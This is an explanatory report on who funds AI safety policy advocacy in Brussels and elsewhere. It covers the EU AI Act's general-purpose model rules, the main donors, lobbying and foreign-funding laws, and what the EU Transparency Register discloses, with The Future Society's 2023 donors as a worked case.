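# Foreign-funding scrutiny of AI policy advocacy in Brussels, India and other jurisdictions

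## Who pays for AI safety advocacy abroad, and what kinds of scrutiny does it meet?

AI safety advocates try to persuade lawmakers and officials to adopt rules against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Outside the United States, much of their money comes from a handful of technology fortunes, mostly American. Journalists, politicians and other campaigners therefore ask whose interests the advocates serve. The funding also brings the advocates under laws on lobbying and foreign money. Most of those laws are not specific to AI and apply to a grant for an AI policy paper as they would to one for a campaign about dams or tobacco.

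### What the advocates ask for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law that these groups try to shape. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a longer set of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. AI safety groups care more about the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build products on.

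Any company that provides a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

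The legal definition of systemic risk, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that depend on the model. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the text reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

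The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page explains that the Office also writes guidelines, draws up codes of practice with developers and outside experts, and investigates suspected breaches. It could not punish anyone during the first year of the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

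Now that the AI Act's rules exist, advocates lobby mostly over how hard the Commission enforces them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter from researchers and civil-society organisations, including SaferAI, that urged the Commission's leaders to use their new powers with resolve. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models because it has so few staff. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

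In November 2026 Pour Demain joined two other non-profits, The Future Society and CeSIA, in an open letter to EU leaders. The letter is fairly ordinary lobbying about budgets, inspections and penalties. Uuk (2026) summarised its requests in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The groups want the Commission to follow up its questions to AI companies with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations. Finally, they ask the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

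### The funders

SaferAI and The Future Society are both backed by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for him. In 2025 twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Software weighted their estimates by how far Tallinn wanted to defer to each of them, and he could adjust the final amounts. The SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, including $336,000 each for The Future Society and the Singapore AI Safety Hub and $311,000 for SaferAI. Part of the SaferAI and Singapore money was conditional on gifts from other donors. The SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, estimates that Tallinn has a fortune of about $900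 million and that 86 percent of the 2025 round went to AI safety.

Tallinn also sits on the five-member board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes grants and lobbies in Brussels. FLI publishes the newsletter that Uuk writes and maintains a website with the text of the AI Act. According to its *Finances* page, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. An earlier version of the page gave unaudited spending of about $17 million for 2024, with 11 percent for media and outreach, so spending on media and outreach roughly tripled in a year.

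The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts more than 1,800 donations since its founding in 2014, but one was far larger than the rest. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* profile values at $665.8 million, their price on paper. Buterin has since said that FLI raised around $500 million in cash from them. Elon Musk had earlier funded FLI's first grant program, for academic research on AI safety. In 2024 FLI took in $85,000 from individual and new donors and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. FLI states that Buterin has no role in its decisions, that Tallinn votes as one of five directors under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others, and that it accepts no money from AI companies, including Musk's, or from any government.

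Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is much larger than either. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). Commitments for 2026 were on track to pass $1 billion, with $352 million in August alone. The couple also fund work outside AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, have committed $4.5 billion over three years to global health charities recommended by GiveWell.

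These totals cover much more than lobbying. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient Giving's post gives no separate total for policy work. Tallinn's grants to SaferAI and The Future Society together make up less than 2 percent of the SFF round. Advocates in Brussels or Singapore receive a small share of the money, although $300,000 can still matter a great deal to a small think tank.

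Funding for AI safety advocacy will probably grow. Coefficient Giving's post mentions preparations for a possible wave of new philanthropic money. One likely source is Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. If some of that goes to AI policy groups, critics will be able to object to donors' financial stake in the industry as well as their nationality.

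### Effective altruism

Critics often treat these donors as one bloc and call it effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists first looked for the charities that save the most lives per dollar. Some then moved to "longtermism", the view that preventing catastrophes such as pandemics, nuclear war or runaway AI should come before causes with quicker results. Through this shift, the movement became a main source of money and staff for AI safety, and many adherents work at the leading AI companies. EA has no single position on regulation. Roytburg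 (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, notes that some EA-aligned groups want a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy paid for technical research, some of it at AI companies.

### Foreign to whom?

Whether any of this money counts as foreign depends on where the recipient sits.

| Whose fortune | Citizenship | Foreign in Brussels? | Foreign in New Delhi? | Foreign in Washington? |
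|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | American | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | American, also South African and Canadian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vitalik Buterin | Canadian, born in Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Estonian, so an EU citizen | No | Yes | Yes |

But a law may classify money by the organisation that sends it rather than the person who earned it. Buterin's gift now belongs to FLI, an American charity, so a grant from it would count as domestic in Washington and as American in Brussels, rather than as Canadian. Tallinn's grants often pass through a charity other than the group that does the work. In the 2025 list, the money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, goes to Founders Pledge, Inc. A European group with such a grant could truthfully describe it as Estonian or as American.

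### Four kinds of scrutiny

Anyone can publicly criticize a group without proving that it broke a rule, though the criticism has no legal force. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI and traces more than $1 billion of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "a top down one". The student and EA blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt is plainly right that the funding is concentrated, since the funders' own figures now exceed hers. Her map is weaker evidence of coordination, because two groups can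 share a donor and a vocabulary without taking orders from anyone. Journalists and NGOs in Brussels have made a similar complaint, mostly about American money and access to officials.

A lobbying register collects disclosures but does not restrict funding. The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that try to influence EU institutions declare their interests and finances. It covers lobbying regardless of who pays for it, so a German carmaker and an American charity file in the same place. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), for instance, lists its registration number on the *About us* page of its AI Act website.

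Permission laws are far stricter, because they forbid an organisation to take foreign money until the state has approved it. India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 (FCRA) is the main example here. Before an Indian think tank can accept a grant from Coefficient Giving, it needs either full registration under the Act or "prior permission", which covers one grant from one named donor.

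Foreign-agent laws require people who act for a foreign party to register. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) covers those who act for a "foreign principal", which might include a Washington consultant who lobbied Congress on AI at the direction of a Canadian foundation. FARA depends on the relationship with the foreign party, and a foreign donation alone does not make anyone an agent. Other countries have dropped the requirement for such a relationship. Russia's 2012 law applied the label "foreign agent" to non-profits that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity". This is formally only disclosure, like the EU register, but the label carries a stigma that a registration number does not.

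### Government money and private money

The funders described here are private citizens and the charities they finance, not governments, and FLI refuses government money. People who worry about foreign influence usually have governments in mind, such as a ministry in Moscow or Beijing that pays for a friendly think tank. The difference is easy to overlook in ordinary argument because "foreign-funded" describes both cases.

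The legal significance of whether a foreign funder is a state or a private donor varies by jurisdiction. Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025, covers political influence work directed by a foreign power, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary grant from an American foundation. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is broader, because a foreign principal can be a company, an organisation or a private person as well as a government. India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) requires government approval for money from a private donor such as Dustin Moskovitz, just as it does for money from a foreign ministry. The EU register's rules on who must sign up don't distinguish between the two either. An AI safety group with a single American grant could therefore have no obligations under the British scheme, but have to make a public declaration in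 Brussels and apply to the Indian government before spending the money there.

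## What have journalists and NGOs objected to in Brussels?

Most of the criticism of AI safety groups in Brussels has come from reporters and other non-profits, and hardly any of it alleges that someone broke a rule. The critics object to Silicon Valley fortunes and the ideas they fund. They mention that the donors are American less often than one might expect. The watchdogs that specialise in exposing lobbyists have instead targeted Google, Microsoft and Meta, and have quoted the safety groups as sources.

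### Musk's money and general-purpose AI

Politico Europe published the first prominent story in late 2022, under the headline *Stop the killer robots! Musk-backed lobbyists fight to save Europe from bad AI*. The story tied the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to Elon Musk and to effective altruism (EA), but it also reported that Google and Microsoft were losing the argument to FLI, and quoted a parliamentary adviser who found the group pragmatic.

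The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was open about its links to effective altruism (EA) and its interest in extinction risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum, it listed its two priorities in Europe as reducing the "(existential) risk" from increasingly powerful AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons, presumably the killer robots of Politico's headline. FLI responds to concerns about Musk by saying that it refuses money from AI companies, including his.

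The dispute with Google and Microsoft was about who should carry the legal burden when one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a use such as screening job applicants. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, reconstructed the dispute from documents that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The Commission had left general-purpose AI out of its 2021 draft of the AI Act. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council (where national governments negotiate EU laws), proposed duties for the companies that build the models. Google complained to the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to those companies. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council next, that the Act needed no special section on general-purpose AI.

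In December 2022 the Council put off the question until the Commission had carried out an impact assessment and a consultation, which left any detailed rules at least eighteen months away. Schyns, who did not think the companies were losing, called the delay a win for Big Tech. Politico and Schyns were probably both right, since the companies failed to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act but did postpone the duties. The final Act imposed some of those duties, so FLI's side got a good part of what it wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory maintains that negotiators severely weakened most of them in December 2023.

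### Who counts as civil society?

Another funder, the European AI & Society Fund, made a sharper complaint about the money. The Fund pools contributions from 14 foundations and in 2023 supported 30 organisations, including groups that work on fundamental rights and social justice. Its *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) describes a "flood" of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism and says this money helped drive talk of existential risk. The Fund also thought that the new technology philanthropies gave their founders too much say and had too few checks on how they spent money.

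Its example was FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Fund noted that FLI presents itself as a civil-society organisation and attends many of the same Brussels forums as the Fund's own grantees. However, most of the letter's signatories already had a voice in policy through industry or academia. The Fund feared that policymakers would mistake FLI's position for the "civil society view" and overlook groups that represent the people AI systems affect.

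On its AI Act website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does call itself the "civil society champion" of the AI recommendations in a United Nations process, alongside the governments of France and Finland. It is less clear that this crowded anyone out. The Fund named no policymaker who had confused the two camps, and the best data from the period suggest otherwise. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded by mid-January 2023. The consumer organisation BEUC had 18, the digital-rights network EDRi 11 and the German NGO AlgorithmWatch 9. All three were among the ten most frequent visitors, but FLI was not. Most members could choose whether to report their meetings, so the count is incomplete, but it gives no sign that AI safety lobbyists monopolised the Parliament's attention.

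The Fund also got an important fact wrong, or at least out of date, when it described FLI as "largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation" without giving a figure. FLI had received a far larger gift from Vitalik Buterin two years earlier. The description might have fitted new donations in a particular year, but not FLI's overall wealth.

The European AI & Society Fund had a stake in the matter, because its grantees were short of money. Many expected to cut or stop their AI work without further grants. They relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded in the United States, on Germany's Bosch foundation and on Luminate, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Fund considered Luminate and the related Omidyar Network exceptions among the technology philanthropies, because they work with Europe's established foundations. So its objection was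 to who controls the grants, what they promote and whom officials then mistake for the public, rather than to American or technology money as such.

### The "billionaire-backed network"

Politico later returned to the subject in London and Washington. In September 2023 it reported on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping the AI plans of Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who was about to host a summit on AI safety. In October it published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

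*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the Washington report, which was about people in government whose salaries came from outside. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a fellow who worked on AI or a related subject. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come directly from OpenAI. All this was legal, because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such placements. Critics in the Politico report worried that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind technology companies now.

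Later stories followed much the same pattern. A reporter traces a wealthy donor's grants to people in policy jobs, notes the donor's ties to AI companies and quotes critics who consider catastrophic risk a distraction. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* took this approach to the Horizon Institute, which places the fellows and received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

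The payments in these stories are solid evidence of access, since a fellow who drafts memos for a senator has an opportunity that few lobbyists get. It is much harder to show that the senator would otherwise have backed different rules, and a list of grants isn't enough to prove it. Politico's reports are also in some tension with each other. They described EA-linked lobbyists beating Google and Microsoft in an argument over regulation in Brussels, while critics in Washington suspected EA-linked advisers of sparing the technology companies from regulation. Both could be true, since the groups and the laws were different, but readers evidently can't infer from a shared link to EA which side someone will take in a particular fight.

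Critics in Washington objected to Dustin Moskovitz's money because he is a billionaire; they could not call it foreign, since he is American. European critics who later cited the American reports were repeating that complaint about billionaires.

### The lobby watchdogs look elsewhere

Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor its German partner, LobbyControl, appears to have published an investigation into who funds AI safety advocacy. They would be the obvious groups in Brussels to do so, because they file freedom-of-information requests, collect leaked lobby papers and trace experts' funding.

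In 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote at length about experts with funding from technology companies. Schyns objected, for example, that Andrea Renda had advised the Commission on AI while he held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Renda saw no conflict of interest. Schyns did not mention FLI or the EA donors, even though FLI was lobbying on general-purpose AI at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (November 2023) twice relies on The Future Society, which later received a grant from Jaan Tallinn, as an authority on advanced AI models, but does not discuss the think tank's funding.

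That report criticises the safety agenda once. Corporate Europe Observatory called the focus on existential risk "useful to Big Tech firms" because it got companies into meetings with politicians and let them promise good behaviour in the distant future while AI was already doing harm. The group blamed the companies that exploit the fear and did not mention the non-profits that spread it.

The most detailed investigation, published on 30 April 2025, concerned the code of practice for general-purpose AI. This voluntary code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had appointed thirteen experts to draft it, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. Google privately complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers.

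Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders and came to the opposite conclusion. According to the Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the developers got their own workshops with the people who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half the invitation list. About 350 other organisations were limited to crowded plenaries and working-group meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could respond with emojis but could not unmute themselves. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft, when officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

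The two NGOs also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. The second contractor was owned by Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third was the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose corporate members included all the large technology companies and pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the NGOs that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. The Commission and the other two contractors had not replied by publication. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the NGOs took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June.

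Two of the sources in this investigation came from AI safety groups. Risto Uuk, FLI's head of EU policy, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was less critical, calling the arrangement a possible compromise because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. The NGOs reported a think tank's membership fees but did not say who funds FLI.

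The difference is partly a matter of principle. Corporate Europe Observatory exists to challenge corporate influence, and Google stands to lose money from a strict code, while FLI sells no AI models. The difference may also be tactical, because the safety groups wanted tougher rules for the same companies. Still, the NGOs ask experts with Google money to account for it, and their readers might reasonably want to know about Buterin's money as well.

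The watchdogs' targets have not changed since. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page describes their January 2026 analysis of the "Digital Omnibus", the Commission's plan to reopen the AI Act and several data-protection laws. They blamed the plan largely on lobbying by big technology companies. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the companies' lobbying positions. Nobody seems to have compared an EU text with the position papers of FLI or The Future Society in the same way, though that would test their influence much better than a chart of grants.

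### AlgorithmWatch's case against longtermism

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) is the fullest European argument against the effective altruist approach to AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the harm that automated systems do to people. They accept that AI poses long-term risks but object, mostly on philosophical grounds, to how effective altruists and longtermists rank those risks.

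The critics first object to what they call technological determinism. They argue that if everyone assumes superintelligence is coming, the only question left is how to make it safe, and citizens lose the chance to ask whether companies should build it. This criticism fits some of its targets better than others. FLI's 2023 letter, for example, asked companies to stop training larger models for six months, so it did not treat AI development as unstoppable.

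The charge of "false precision" is that effective altruists put numbers on things nobody can measure. It is aimed at calculations that multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Suppose that a project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. In expectation, the project would save a million lives, more than almost any hospital. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, the figure falls to a thousand, and nobody can run an experiment to find out which guess is right. Loi and colleagues contrast a coin, which anyone can toss repeatedly, with surveys of AI researchers about when they expect human-level AI, which collect opinions about something that has never happened.

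They also suspect that this method favours dangers with a short, easily modelled path to disaster. Human rights violations could erode democracy, a weaker democracy could fail to cooperate with others, and the world could then be unable to deal with a real existential threat. They consider that chain about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that showing how common the bias is would require empirical research.

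This is a good argument against treating a made-up probability as a measurement. It is weaker against AI safety advocacy in general, which does not depend on counting trillions of future people. A 1 percent chance of AI killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could be reason enough for someone who believed that estimate to want strict rules. Refusing to give a number does not avoid judging the risk, because a government that ignores the risk has in effect decided that it is small.

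The "illusion of neutrality" follows from the arithmetic. According to Loi and colleagues, a campaign to prevent extinction tacitly adopts one view of ethics, though it looks politically neutral because almost everybody is against extinction. Many people regard a right as a limit that no benefit elsewhere can justify crossing, and such a right can't be included in a sum. The calculation therefore leaves out dignity and justice, which are hard to count.

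Only a few of the paper's claims concern money:

- Effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its political allies.
- Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research.
- An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI.

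The first claim is right about the resources, and the $336 million now looks small compared with Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026. Loi and colleagues are less convincing about the politics. They saw an affinity with the Trump administration in particular, but two months later the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, was attacking EA billionaires.

The Katz example comes from Washington, and the paper gives no equivalent from Brussels. Loi and colleagues compare it, for European readers, to a foundation placing an adviser with a member of the European Parliament who then chairs the committee writing the EU's AI rules, but they do not say this has happened. For the wider spread of EA money and staff, they cite Politico and the European AI & Society Fund. Two years earlier, the Fund had described AlgorithmWatch as one of its field's "anchor" organisations, so the critics were partly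 citing a source from their own circle.

The most important claim for Brussels is that longtermists concentrate on risks that do not threaten AI companies' business. The lobbying record does not fit this well, because Google and Microsoft tried in 2022 and 2023 to avoid the duties on general-purpose models that FLI wanted. As evidence of the companies' priorities, Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found more research posts for speculative dangers than for social impact. This is some evidence about hiring at two companies, but very little about non-profits that want regulators to fine those companies.

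### American money in Brussels think tanks

In October 2025 the criticism turned to the nationality of funders, though AI safety was not the target. In *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking*, Salsabil Fayed, Alistair Keepe and Ada Homolova of the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money found that the most influential think tanks in Brussels get a third of their funding from American sources.

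The Good Lobby (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for fairer lobbying, reported that at least €115 million of about €350 million in think tank funding came from American companies and philanthropies, making the United States the largest national source. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than €7 million on leading Brussels think tanks in 2023. The Good Lobby slightly misstated the headline finding when it wrote that Americans fund over a third of the think tanks, since its figures show that they provide about a third of the money.

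If these totals cover the same year, the three big technology companies supplied only about 6 percent of the American money. Much of the rest must have come from foundations and other companies. The World Resources Institute, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council were among the organisations most dependent on American donors. All three are based in Washington, so their American donors are not foreign to them, though their work in Brussels could still be questioned as foreign-funded.

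The Good Lobby's summary names Bill Gates among the philanthropists but no AI safety funder. The same worry would apply to AI safety funders, because officials give think tanks privileged access on the assumption that they are independent, and a donor could gain influence through one without ever registering a lobbyist. There is also some evidence of political pressure. US authorities had sent letters to some European think tanks that take American money, warning them against holding events on gender or diversity. Such pressure from a government is more alarming than a foundation with strong views.

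The French government's planning body has since also worried about the opposite problem. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2026) lists the withdrawal of American foundations among the shocks destabilising policy research in Brussels, and fears that donors hostile to European interests could take advantage of the uncertainty. A think tank made vulnerable by its reliance on an American funder can become more so when that funder leaves.

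### Effective altruists in the AI Office

The most recent criticism is about officials' beliefs rather than grants. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism. MLex, a news service for regulatory specialists, published the article on 25 March and labelled it "Comment". Bertuzzi described a contest between effective altruists and an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. In his view, the catastrophe-focused agenda holds "increasing sway" and could influence how the Office regulates companies.

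The safety unit is small enough that a dozen like-minded people could have considerable influence. But a "link" may be anything from a past fellowship to a few conferences, and the differences matter. An official who used to work for a grantee of Coefficient Giving might favour former colleagues. One who only read William MacAskill at university has a point of view, as does a colleague who trained as a human-rights lawyer. The Commission also pays its officials itself, whereas in Washington a foundation paid people to work in government.

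It also makes sense for a unit that deals with the most dangerous models to hire people who have studied them, and EA donors have paid for much of that training. The Commission could hardly avoid such recruits without excluding much of the field. It could still make sure that lawyers and social scientists work alongside them and that officials declare past grants.

The code of practice illustrates how hard it is to trace the effect of such beliefs. Its second draft required companies to deal with "systemic" risks, such as nuclear dangers and loss of human oversight, and put other risks in a weaker category. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list to the optional one. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft had asked for that change in identical wording, though the drafters may have had their own reasons to agree.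 Someone who had read only Bertuzzi might instead suspect effective altruists of pushing discrimination aside to focus on catastrophic risks.

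## What does the EU Transparency Register reveal, and what does it leave out?

To check the critics' claims about money in Brussels, a reader can look up an AI safety group in the EU Transparency Register. The register is fairly good at showing which organisations supply most of a group's money. It is poor at showing how much a charity spends on lobbying, because charities have not had to disclose this since 2021. It also names the organisation that sent the money, but that may tell a reader very little about whose money it was.

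### How a "mandatory" register works

The European Parliament and the Commission opened a joint register in 2011. They added incentives to sign up in 2014, when the Council joined as an observer, according to the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025). All three institutions signed the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union), which sets the current rules. The Agreement commits the institutions to making registration a condition of certain kinds of access. It does not bind lobbyists, so lobbying without registering is not illegal.

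The rules cover any activity meant to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions, including meetings, consultation responses, open letters, position papers, opinion polls and research. A group that never meets an official can still qualify as a lobbyist if it publishes a paper to influence how the AI Office enforces the AI Act.

Some of the register's exemptions matter for AI policy. It doesn't cover people acting in a strictly personal capacity. It also doesn't cover answers to "direct and specific requests" from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise, so a think tank whose experts officials call for advice may do some of its most influential work outside the rules. Foreign embassies are exempt too, so an American diplomat can lobby a commissioner without the registration number that an American foundation needs. Consultancies that lobby for foreign governments are not exempt.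 ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for lobbying transparency, welcomed their inclusion, and the Commission has since proposed a separate directive on lobbying for non-EU governments.

Each institution decides which kinds of access require registration. Commissioners, their political staff (the "cabinets") and the heads of Commission departments meet only registered lobbyists, and the Commission extended the rule to its other managers in 2025. Parliament gives access passes only to people from registered organisations. Its members approved the 2021 Agreement by 645 votes to 5, with 49 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Interinstitutional agreement on mandatory transparency register*). They also wanted Parliament to require anyone who speaks at a committee event to register. A group that stays off the register can still publish papers, brief journalists and talk to junior officials.

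### What companies and charities declare

Every registrant gives its address, its goals, the EU laws it wants to influence and the number of people who lobby for it, in full-time equivalents. It also declares any EU grant towards its running costs. Beyond that, companies and charities report quite different things.

A company estimates its annual spending on EU lobbying and reports it in the register as a bracket. The lowest bracket is under €10,000 and the highest is €10 million or more. The brackets widen as spending rises, from €100,000 wide for a company that spends €450,000 to €1 million wide for one that spends €9.5 million. A company that hires a consultancy names it and gives a bracket for the fee. The consultancy lists the client and the revenue from that client in its own entry, so a reader can compare the two entries.

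An organisation that says it represents no commercial interests gives its total budget and its main types of funding, such as grants or donations. It must also name any contributor whose money exceeds both €10,000 and 10 percent of the budget, and state the amount. It has not had to declare a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021, as LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) points out. (LobbyFacts is a website that archives register entries.)

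Google has to estimate what it spends on lobbying but not list its shareholders, while a charity has to name its main donors but not estimate its lobbying spending. The charity's information is more useful to someone worried about foreign or billionaire funding, but nearly useless to someone who wants to know which side lobbies harder.

The 10 percent rule also exempts larger donations as an organisation's budget grows. A think tank with a budget of €300,000 must name anyone who gives more than €30,000, but one with a budget of €40 million could accept €3.9 million from a donor without naming them. Eleven donors who each gave 9 percent of a budget could fund almost all of it without being named. Organisations also don't have to state a contributor's nationality, so nobody can use the register to calculate total foreign funding for AI advocacy or anything else.

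### Who checks the entries

The transparency units of the three institutions form the register's Secretariat. It checks whether applicants qualify and monitors data quality, but the Agreement makes registrants "ultimately responsible" for accuracy. Anyone can complain about a registrant within a year of the alleged breach, with evidence that makes the breach reasonably probable. The registrant then has 20 working days to respond.

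If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it within those 20 days, the Secretariat closes the case and the registrant stays on the register. In other cases the Secretariat can issue instructions and a formal warning. It removes registrants that still don't comply. For serious breaches it can also publish the decision and ban the organisation from registering again for 20 working days to two years. A banned organisation can ask the three institutions' secretaries-general for a review, and then go to the EU's Court of Justice or the European Ombudsman.

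The Agreement provides for no fines, but a think tank that depends on access to officials would probably fear removal from the register more than a small fine. A large company has less to fear from removal, since its trade associations could keep lobbying for it.

### The Future Society's donors

The Future Society is a useful test case because it is a small think tank that works almost entirely on AI. It is an American charity with its head office in Boston, and it gave the same address for its EU office. It declared a budget of €1,990,992 for 2023, according to LobbyFacts. It therefore had to name anyone who gave more than €199,099.

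| Contributor in 2023 | Amount | Share of budget | Above the naming threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% | Yes |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% | Yes |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% | No |

The Future Society named the McGovern foundation although it didn't have to. The five contributions come to 96.5 percent of its budget. Sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, supplied another 10 to 12.5 percent of its revenue. The total exceeds 100 percent because the contributions are measured against budget and the sponsorship against revenue, so the shares in the table are slightly imprecise.

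The register reveals much more about donors than the published tax returns of US public charities, which can legally omit donors' names. But readers can't tell from the names alone whose money it is.

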